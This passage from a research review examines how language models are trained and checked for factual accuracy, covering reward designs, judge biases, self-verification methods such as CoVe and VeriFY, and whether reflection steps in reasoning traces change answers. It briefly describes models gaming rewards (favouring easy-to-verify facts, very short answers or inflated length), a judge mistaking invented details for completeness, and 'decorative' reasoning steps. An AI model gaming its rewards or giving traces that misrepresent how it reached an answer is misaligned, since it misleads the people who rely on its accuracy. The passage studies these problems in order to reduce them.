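In mathematics, longer traces by themselves make little difference to accuracy. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many solutions from each of 25 models and paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan for the same problem. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces were half a percentage point less accurate on average. Without the pairing, long traces look considerably worse, because models tend to write them on attempts that are going badly. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were 1.9 points more accurate with longer traces, but this gain was associated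 with additional checking, not with restatement or elaboration. These results may not apply to recalling facts, but they are a reason not to assume that a longer trace makes a biography more accurate.

### Why judges can prefer less accurate answers

A win rate above 50% suggests that answers are still relevant, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate. The clearest example is QwQ-32B, which beat Qwen 2.5 32B in 68.0% of comparisons although its precision was 13 points lower. QwQ's answers also contained five more supported claims on average, which a reader could reasonably value. On FACTORY, however, the two models made almost the same number of supported claims (8.8 and 8.9), and QwQ's precision was 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 75.7% of the time.

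One possible reason is that judges favour long answers, but studies of this bias disagree. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found it in all the model judges it tested on spoken dialogue, at 17.3% on average. People showed the same preference at 12.9%, so part of the bias may reflect real advantages of longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found almost no effect of length in any of them. It describes the bias as much weaker than in 2023 studies, but warns against extending this result to other tasks.

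*Judging the Judges* (2026) helps to reconcile these findings. It found that most judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. GPT-4o, which judged Chen and colleagues' answers, penalized filler but rewarded more complete answers. This suggests a different reason for QwQ's success. GPT-4o did not look anything up, so it could mistake invented details for completeness.

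Length bias also does not explain the results of the online experiment well. The version with 61 claims per answer had a lower win rate than the main model with 40, and the precision-and-detail version, with 49, had the lowest. GPT-4o's judgments evidently reflected something other than length, most likely the loss of relevance that Chen and colleagues found when they read the answers.

If the judge does reward plausible inventions, the main model's 54.4% win rate is somewhat more impressive, because the model had removed half of its unsupported claims, some of which would have looked like useful detail.

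### Rewarding facts the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates detail from accuracy in another way. Its method, KLCF, does the fact-checking before training. The base model answers each question, and another model checks the claims in the answer against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist of facts that the base model can produce and that a good answer should include.

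During training, a program compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. Recall is the share of all items that are consistent, and checklist precision is the share of mentioned items that are consistent. A second model, trained on the earlier verdicts, estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true, and the truthfulness reward is the average of these probabilities. Scoring requires no search during training, so it takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 11 for a parallel version of VeriScore.

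The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from its base model. LongWiki consists of long questions based on Wikipedia, and its recall counts up to 32 supported claims. The win rates compare each version with the base model.

| Reward | LongWiki recall (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | FACTORY precision (%) | FACTORY win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.1 | 43.5 | 31.4 | – |
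| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 81.5 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 68.1 | 55.2 | 35.0 | 65.5 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 49.2 | 15.3 |

Training with the truthfulness reward alone raised precision by 29 points on LongWiki but cut recall by almost half, and the judge rejected most of the FACTORY answers. Chen and colleagues had feared these effects from a precision reward, though recall did not fall on LongFact. The truthfulness reward is a plain average without a term like the added 1 in their formula, so a single safe claim can earn nearly the full reward. The difference between the two experiments' results is consistent with the idea that the added 1 protects against very short answers, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

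Combining the two rewards improved both recall and precision, with smaller gains in precision. The high win rates should be interpreted with some caution, because the comparison is with a base model that has not learned to follow instructions, and the reward included a score from a model trained on human preferences. When Li and colleagues started from a distilled reasoning model instead, KLCF won 79.3% of comparisons on LongFact. Ordinary training with a FActScore reward won only 29.6%, although the two methods had almost the same precision there.

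### All-or-nothing rewards

Other researchers give credit only for error-free answers. In theory, this strongly favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of having no errors, while one with forty has a 13% chance.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B by giving an answer 1 point if the reference documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. Its biographies became shorter and more accurate. The number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, while the share that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. Multiplying these figures shows that correct claims per biography rose from roughly 5 to 6, while wrong claims fell from roughly 12 to 2. The model also learned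 to decline about 30% of the biography questions.

That is an excellent trade, but brevity helps most when a model knows little about the subject. The same model did worse on LongFact, where it started out about 90% accurate. By the same calculation, it lost 6 correct claims per answer to remove 2 wrong ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tried to restore the lost detail. When they rewarded answers for making more claims, the answers became longer but were the least accurate of the options compared. When they asked a judge to choose the more informative of the new and old answers, the number of claims barely changed. They suspect that the judge favored the new answers for their accuracy, even though it was told to ignore accuracy.

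*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports much less loss of detail from a similar reward. A program retrieves documents and gives an answer 1 point if nothing in it contradicts them. The share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. (The paper gives the starting share as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another.) The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when the reward was VeriScore precision.

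Different definitions of an error may explain why one method shortened answers and the other did not. Wang, Yang and colleagues penalised every claim that the documents did not confirm. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised only claims that the documents contradicted, which allowed true but little-known facts to remain, along with inventions that no document mentioned. The second team also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, which the first did not, and stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%.

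Their comparison does not show that all-or-nothing rewards are better than Chen and colleagues' full reward. By their description, the VeriScore version used only the percentage of correct claims and left out the relevance term, which raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in the Llama experiment.

### Rewards for the steps in the trace

A reward based only on the final answer can leave false statements in the reasoning uncorrected. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) analyse why training with such a reward may even produce more of them. Their analysis and experiments cover mathematics and questions with short answers, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

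Training that rewards only correct answers can fail for three reasons. First, when correct answers are rare, most attempts produce no update and an occasional success produces a large one. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the variance of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), and its typical fluctuation relative to its average is √((1 − p)/p). This ratio is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Second, the model has to keep trying unlikely answers to find the rare correct ones, so it continues to produce false statements. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so the training signal is zero and the mistake persists.

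Li and Ng's factuality-aware method, FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning trace against supplied evidence. A sentence gets 1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if neither applies, as with "Wait" or "Aha". These scores count toward the total reward and also adjust the training update for individual sentences, so false sentences become less likely and true ones more likely whether or not the final answer was right. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5 and Llama models.

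Training on long answers with a graded precision reward largely avoids the first and third problems. Four answers to one question rarely have exactly the same precision, so the differences between them almost always provide a training signal. An all-or-nothing reward brings both problems back, because a detailed answer from a small model almost always contains errors.

Scoring the trace has not clearly helped with long answers. When Wang, Yang and colleagues checked every claim in the trace, results improved on questions with a supplied document but got worse on LongFact. They suggest that the checker marked tentative ideas as false claims, although the model later corrected them. Their preferred version scores a short summary of the reasoning instead.

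### When the reward favours completeness

The opposite mistake is to reward coverage without precision. Developers often train models with rubrics, which list the points that a good answer to a particular question should contain. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using the share of rubric points covered as the only reward. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the average answer became almost four times as long, and the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original. The same reward did less damage on science questions, where answers grew by two-thirds and the win rate was 38.6%.

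Their alternative, called FORK, divides the answer into sentences and counts a sentence towards precision only if it is correct and necessary. Each rubric point has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary, even if it is true. The reward combines this precision with coverage using a harmonic mean.

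| Reward, medical questions | Coverage (%) | Correct and necessary sentences (%) | Answer length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

FORK kept most of the added coverage, with answers less than half as long as those from training for coverage alone. It would also handle the Wildes answer better than a single comparison between whole answers, because every sentence about immigration law would lose its credit. However, the method depends on a good rubric, and a language model judges factual correctness without searching for evidence. Ryu and colleagues also found that the models they considered as graders judged necessity less reliably than correctness.

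### One model, scored automatically

Chen and colleagues' main result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may respond differently. Li and colleagues used KLCF to improve precision and recall in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that online factuality training can work at more than one model size. But they used a different reward, so this does not confirm that Chen and colleagues' formula would work as well in other models.

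All the scores are automatic, and no human checked them. The training and evaluation versions of VeriScore both count a claim as unsupported if Google search results don't confirm it, so a model could improve under both by choosing facts that are easy to find online. Some of the 11 unsupported claims that disappeared from each answer may have been true but obscure.

As with DPO, the experiment did not include a version trained without traces. That comparison matters because Li and colleagues improved a model that answers without a trace. When they applied KLCF to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its recall on LongFact rose from 41.2% to 68.6% and its precision from 78.8% to 80.8%. At least some of the gains from online training are therefore possible without written reasoning.

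## Can a model be trained to check its own facts without looking anything up?

A model can be trained to check its own answers to short questions, within limits. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained small models to test an answer with a second question before committing to it. After this training, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gave fewer than half as many wrong answers to trivia questions, mainly because it declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It lost few of its right answers.

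The result is surprising because the model checks its facts against the same memory it used to write them. In mathematics, a model can check an answer by solving the problem another way. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained only to verify their own solutions solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to generate solutions, and wrote shorter traces. But a model can't work out the year a hospital opened by reasoning. If it has learned the wrong year, it may repeat the error when it checks.

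### When a second question helps

A single answer doesn't show how close a model came to giving a different one, but asking the same question again can, without any new information. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use *confabulation* for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the model may answer differently next time. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

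Their measure, semantic entropy, uses several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. In its simplest form it is

H = −Σ p(m) · log p(m)

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. Ten answers that all agree give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in about 79% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true scored only 70%.

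Re-asking, like the self-labelled preference pairs described earlier, fails when a model repeats the same error every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's most likely answer to each question with 15 more sampled with some randomness, and calls an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers mean the same. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, re-asking can therefore detect a smaller share of the remaining errors.

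Semantic entropy scored between 36% and 54% on self-consistent errors, compared with 82% to 92% on the others. This was partly guaranteed, because semantic entropy measures variation between answers and Tan and colleagues had selected errors that never varied. Asking the model directly also worked less well, at 53% to 75% instead of 67% to 85%, which is more telling because the selection did not guarantee it. A probe trained on labelled answers scored 75% to 86%, so the models' internal states contained some information about these errors that was missing from their answers.

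Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words. A differently worded question may lead the model to other stored facts and expose an error that repetition misses. If the model makes the same error however the question is worded, asking it more questions won't expose the error.

### Chain-of-Verification, the prompting method behind the idea

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, CoVe, that requires no training. It prompts a model to draft an answer, write questions that test the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and revise the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

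On list questions like this one, about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. Recalling where a named politician was born, as the checking questions require, is easier than recalling politicians born in a given city. CoVe uses this difference by turning a hard question into several easier ones.

If the model can see its draft while it answers the checking questions, it tends to repeat the draft's errors. This happens in the *joint* version, where it writes the questions and answers in one pass. In the *factored* version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. A further version adds a step that compares each new answer with the draft. The table shows the results for biographies, scored with FActScore. The last two columns are rough estimates, made by multiplying precision by the number of facts.

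| Llama 65B | Precision (%) | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones. Simply shortening the answers would achieve far less. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, precision rose by only 1.4 points.

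Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder set of list questions, the factored version reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no ones. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question, whether or not the claim was true.

The "let me check" passages in Chen and colleagues' traces resemble the joint version, the weakest of the three, because the model writes them with its earlier statements still in its context.

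### How VeriFY turns the check into training data

VeriFY, a method from Altinisik and colleagues, trains a model to write this kind of check in its trace. Each training example starts with a TriviaQA question and goes through the stages in the table. The example question is who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared.

| Stage | Who writes it | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
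| First answer | The model | Dwight D. Eisenhower |
| Verification question | A larger model, Gemma-3-27B | Which US leader was in office in the year the strip first appeared? |
| Independent answer | The model, without its first answer | Harry S. Truman |
| Second answer to the original question | The model, given the verification question and its answer | Harry S. Truman |
| Consistency judgement | Gemma-3-27B | The first and second answers disagree |
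| Final response | Follows from the judgement | The model lacks the knowledge to answer |

Truman is correct because the strip began in 1950. The model recalled his name twice but still declined to answer. The consistency judgement can show that two answers conflict, but not which one is true, so VeriFY abstains whenever they differ. If they agree, the model gives its first answer.

Rephrasing is one of nine ways to form the verification question. If the model has wrongly named Toronto as the capital of Canada, a rephrased question could be "Which city is the seat of Canada's national government?" An *inverse* question would be "Which country is Toronto the capital of?", and a *justification* question would be "Why is Toronto the capital of Canada?" The last two contain the wrong answer, so the model's reply isn't fully independent, even though it can't see its first answer. When each strategy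 was tested alone, rephrasing gave the best balance between avoiding errors and keeping right answers, but the differences were small. The final method mixes the four best strategies.

### Training on a trace that contains false answers

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the *Peanuts* trace would make "Eisenhower" a more likely answer, although the purpose of the example is to show that it is wrong. VeriFY avoids this by masking, which means leaving some of the text out of the loss. Its *minimal masking* version uses

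L = −Σⱼ (1 − Hⱼ) · Σₜ log p(t | x, all earlier text in the trace)

x is the question, j indexes the stages, and t indexes the tokens in stage j. Hⱼ is 1 if stage j contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, the loss excludes the first answer but includes the verification question, both Truman answers, the judgement and the abstention. "Eisenhower" stays in the context for the later stages, so the model can learn to respond to a false answer without learning to produce it.

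The researchers set the labels by comparing the first and second answers with TriviaQA's reference answer. The verification question has no reference answer, so two larger models judged the reply to it.

A stricter version, *span masking*, leaves out everything up to and including the last false answer. In the *Peanuts* trace, this gives the same result as minimal masking because only the first stage is false. If the second answer were also false, the model would learn only from the judgement and the final response with span masking.

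Models trained without masking gave fewer right answers than those trained with minimal masking in all eight cases, but also fewer wrong answers in five, even though they were trained on false statements. They probably made fewer errors because every training trace with a false first answer ends in an abstention. A model that learns from the whole trace may learn to give a wrong answer, contradict it and then decline, even when it could have answered correctly. Altinisik and colleagues also attribute the unnecessary abstentions to training on false content, but did not test how it causes them.

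### Results on trivia questions

The researchers compared VeriFY with two simpler methods. *Knowledge probing* fine-tunes the model on its own answers to the training questions, with the wrong ones replaced by "I don't know". The model learns which questions to decline but doesn't write out a check of its answers. *Self-consistency* involves no training. The model answers once normally and several more times with random sampling, and it gives the first answer only if at least half of the others agree with it.

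The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions. An abstention counts as unnecessary if the starting model had answered that question correctly.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Unnecessary abstentions | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.0 | 22.0 | – | 0.9 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
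| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

With minimal masking, the model declined 16% of the questions. The starting model had answered about 30% of those correctly, compared with the nearly 77% expected if the model had declined questions at random, so the check helps identify likely errors. Across all eight models, minimal masking reduced wrong answers by 32% to 70% and right answers by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

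VeriFY has only a small advantage over self-consistency for Gemma-2-9B, with 0.3 points more right answers and 1.6 points fewer wrong ones, based on one training run per method. The advantage looks much larger for some small models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, whose right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8% with self-consistency but only to 50.0% with VeriFY. However, the researchers observed that small Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether two answers agreed. VeriFY's training judgements came from a 27-billion-parameter model, so part of the difference may reflect the quality of the judge. VeriFY's clearer practical advantage is that it needs only one trace per question instead of a set of sampled answers.

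Training also produced some new right answers. After minimal masking, Gemma-2-9B declined 4.8% of questions that it had previously answered correctly. Without new right answers, it could have got at most 72.2% right, but it got 74.3%. The same calculation for all eight models gives a minimum of 1 to 5 new right answers per hundred questions, depending on the model. Some of these may come from practice on TriviaQA or from questions that the starting model had declined, so they don't establish that the check corrected anything.

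### Other questions and other models' traces

Gemma-2-9B kept much of the benefit on question sets it had not trained on. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, NQ-Open questions come from real Google searches, and FreshQA includes questions about recent or changing facts. Each cell gives the percentages of right and wrong answers. The FreshQA figure for VeriFY comes from multiplying its precision by the share of questions it answered.

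| Question set | Starting model | Knowledge probing | VeriFY, minimal masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.0 / 46.7 | 15.7 / 8.5 | 30.2 / 23.7 |
| NQ-Open | 49.7 / 43.2 | 30.1 / 12.6 | 43.7 / 24.3 |
| FreshQA | 44.0 / 44.0 | 26.2 / 12.8 | 38.4 / 27.6 |

On the other three datasets, VeriFY removed a smaller share of wrong answers than on TriviaQA and lost more right ones, but it kept far more right answers than knowledge probing did. It was about as precise as self-consistency on HotpotQA and two to three points more precise on the other two. On FreshQA, over a quarter of all questions still received a wrong answer. Checking from memory is least likely to help there, because a model with outdated knowledge can give the same outdated answer to both the original question and the one used to check it.

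Training a model on another model's traces mostly failed when the two models came from different families. After training on Gemma-2-2B's traces, Qwen2.5-3B declined 4.0% of questions and was right on 57.8% of those it answered, the same as before training. Gemma-2-9B declined only 1.5% of questions after training on Qwen2.5-7B's traces.

Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each model family represents uncertainty differently internally. The failure would be surprising if a trained model abstained only because it had compared two written answers, since it could learn that comparison from any model's traces. Training may instead mainly tie abstention to the model's own signs of uncertainty. Or the training may have been too short for a model to learn an unfamiliar style of trace, since two passes through the data amount to fewer than 300 updates.

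Differences in knowledge probably matter too. Within the Gemma family, the 9-billion-parameter model declined 17% of questions after training on the smaller model's traces, but the smaller model declined only 4% after training on the larger one's. The larger model's traces contain confident answers to many questions that the smaller one can't answer, so the smaller one learns to answer questions it should decline.

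### The model never sees a check fail

Before training, the researchers removed every trace in which the check gave a misleading result.

| First answer | The two answers agree | The two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept: the model answers | Removed |
| Wrong | Removed | Kept: the model abstains |

The filter gives the model a clear training signal, but it makes checking look more reliable than it is. In the filtered data, the first answer is always right when the check agrees with it. The filter removes the traces in the lower left cell, where the model repeated its error when asked a new question. Those traces would have shown that two matching answers can both be wrong.

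The model may learn to trust agreement too much, though this is inferred rather than measured. Gemma-2-9B's remaining errors are consistent with this inference. With minimal masking, Gemma answered 84% of the TriviaQA questions, and 11.5% of those answers were wrong. If the model follows the pattern it learned, it found agreement in its own trace before giving each of these wrong answers. Altinisik and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

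Keeping the removed traces would create other problems. A trace that repeats an error and ends in the wrong answer would teach the model a false fact, while one that ends in an abstention would contradict its own finding that the answers agreed. One possibility would be to end some consistent traces with a cautious answer, so that the model learns that agreement supports an answer but does not prove it.

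The checks in the training data also have an advantage over those the trained model later writes. The larger model had the reference answer when it wrote the verification questions, whereas the trained model has to write its questions without it. The larger model's instructions forbade hints, but the example in those instructions adds that the Canadian city "houses the Parliament buildings", which makes Ottawa easier to recall.

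Second, the model wrote its independent answers in separate prompts. In use, it writes the whole trace in one pass, so its first answer is already in the context when it answers the verification question. This arrangement worked worst in CoVe. VeriFY may partly overcome the problem, because training shows the model many examples of answers that differ from the first one. Testing a version that runs the verification question in a separate prompt would show how much the single pass reduces accuracy.

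### From short questions to long answers

All of VeriFY's tests use questions with one short answer. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and the model would have to choose which ones to check, remove those that fail and keep the text coherent. If it abstained from the whole answer because one date was doubtful, it would also discard the correct claims.

The closest evidence that checking from memory can work on longer text comes from CoVe's experiment on biographies, where checking removed about half of the unsupported facts and 5% of the supported ones. VeriFY had similar results on trivia, removing 56% of Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers and 4% of its right ones. This is encouraging, but CoVe used separate prompts for its checks, so its experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to do the same within one trace.

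Farquhar and colleagues also tested re-asking on paragraph-length biographies. They split GPT-4's texts about 21 people into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim might answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. Like CoVe, this method needs no training, but it requires several new answers for every claim.

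Developers have trained a larger general model partly on traces like VeriFY's. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter Arabic and English model from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where VeriFY was also developed. The model scored 59.5 on a hallucination benchmark, compared with 58.3 for Google's chat version of the same base model. The score reflects all the model's further training, including knowledge probing, so it is weak evidence of the verification traces' effect.

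### What a lookup adds

Adding a search to VeriFY's check could reveal errors that the model repeats under every wording and settle which of two conflicting answers is right. In the *Peanuts* example, a reliable source would let the model answer "Truman" instead of declining. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines CoVe with retrieved documents for this reason and warns that CoVe alone may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

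Dhuliawala and colleagues compared their best version of CoVe with PerplexityAI, which searches for evidence. CoVe was more precise overall (71.4% compared with 61.6%), but PerplexityAI was better on very rare facts and wrote much longer biographies. Multiplying precision by length gives about 25 supported facts per biography for PerplexityAI and 9 for CoVe. The two systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

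Asking a different model is an outside check that takes fewer resources. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's internal states to detect errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding Llama-3.1-70B raised the detection score from 82.5% to 87.9%. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little.

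Models can also learn when to search. EAVer, the trained scorer described earlier, does this, but it checks answers that another model has already written. A model trained to search while checking its own draft would also have to learn to use the evidence properly when it rewrites the text.

Even when a search succeeds, the model can still add claims that the evidence doesn't support. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) tests whether models can write long texts using only a supplied list of claims. The paper's model, PIC-LM, raised factual precision by 30.5% on a birthplace verification task as part of a complete system for writing factual answers. A lookup therefore helps most when the model also limits its final answer to what the evidence supports.

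## Do the checking steps in a reasoning trace correct anything?

In mathematics, checking steps do correct wrong answers, but not often. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the passages in which reasoning models re-examine an answer they have already reached. Over 90% of these passages left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These few corrections still made the models slightly more accurate. Checking may work differently in long factual answers, where it can also help by leading the model to leave out a doubtful claim.

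### Counting corrections in mathematics

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A long trace often contains several *candidate answers*, points where the model has reached a possible solution but keeps writing. The researchers used a language model to mark every line that answered the problem, without judging whether the answer was right. People reviewed 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. A program then compared each candidate with the correct solution.

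The text between one candidate and the next is a *reflection*, and its type depends on what happens to the answer.

| Answer before | Answer after | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

A confirmatory reflection can therefore confirm a mistake. The percentages also make checking look less useful than it is, because a model can correct an error once and then confirm the new answer many times. If it confirms the new answer nine times, only 10% of its reflections are corrective, even though the first one made the solution right.

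Comparing the first candidate with the final answer avoids this problem. By that measure, everything the models wrote after the first candidate raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a first candidate, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The text it would otherwise have written thus removed about a fifth of its errors. (A small model detected the candidates, and it may have stopped some traces too early, which would exaggerate the loss.)

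The models reflected more on the easier problems than on those from the AIME, a difficult American math competition, so their checking was not concentrated on the problems they were most likely to get wrong.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, concluded that a model's later solutions replace a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. They excluded cases in which the first and later solutions were both right. Among the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, 15.5% went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 14.4% and 2.9%.

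Kang and colleagues' stopping test gave a conflicting result. On the same competition, Qwen3-8B scored 70.8% with its full traces and 65.0% when it had to stop at its first candidate answer. Part of the conflict may arise because one team divided traces into whole solutions and the other divided them at every candidate answer. The stopping test is better evidence of whether later text helps, because it measures the answer a user would receive.

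### What models learn from traces full of checks

Kang and colleagues tested whether training on reflections is useful, given how little the reflections correct. They fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics traces with different amounts of reflection.

They started with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and contained the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the traces at the first candidate answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. After each cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and had the model that wrote the trace complete the answer. The sets ranged from no re-examination, in traces cut at the first candidate, to five rounds of it, in traces cut at the sixth.

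Longer traces would give a model more text to learn from, so the researchers limited every set to 28 million tokens. Under this limit, the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

Among models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, those trained on the longest traces were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, despite seeing half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models trained on the longest traces also wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens per trace after the first answer.

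Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text shows the student several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it solve new problems at the first attempt, but they did not test this explanation directly. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. In two models they compared before and after this training, first answers became 7.7 and 4.6 points more accurate, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

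The training traces may have contained too few real corrections. To test this, the researchers took about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a corrective reflection and one in which the answer was right throughout. They varied the share of problems for which the training data used the corrective trace. The table shows how often the trained models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one.

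| Share of corrective traces | Llama: wrong answers corrected | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: wrong answers corrected | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Training on more corrections did not teach either model to correct its own errors. A model can apparently learn to reproduce the text of a correction without getting better at detecting its errors.

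Chen and colleagues trained a model on traces that recheck doubtful details, and its answers became more precise. That improvement alone is not evidence that the model's own checks correct errors, because training on the checks may instead have made its first statements more accurate. This benefit may be smaller for facts than for mathematics, since rechecking a date rarely teaches a model a new method for finding dates.

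### Testing whether a step affects the answer

Researchers can use a *causal test* to find out whether a model uses a particular step, which counting changes in the answer can't show. They alter or remove the step, leave the rest of the trace as it was, have the model answer again, and see whether the answer changes.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with mathematics traces by slightly changing the numbers in a step. They then added the words "The final result is" and measured the probability of the model's original answer. Their True-Thinking Score for a step s is

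TTS(s) = ½ · ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| )

Here a is the model's original answer, C is the text before the step, and s′ and C′ are versions with altered numbers. Every input also includes the question.

The first difference measures how much the model relies on the step when the earlier text is intact. It can be close to zero even for a good check, because the earlier text already contains the answer. The second measures how much the step helps the model reach its original answer when the earlier numbers are wrong, as a check should. Suppose altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 88% after intact text, and from 30% to 10% after altered text. The differences are 0.02 and 0.20, and the score is 0.11.

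Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it looks useful but has almost no effect on the answer, with a cut-off of 0.005. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, so it was generally lower for larger models but still substantial.

Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. Sometimes the model's earlier numbers were wrong and its check was right, but it still gave the wrong answer. The researchers could make a model use more of these checks by adjusting its internal states while it processed them. At best, this worked in about 51% of the cases in which the model had ignored a correct check.

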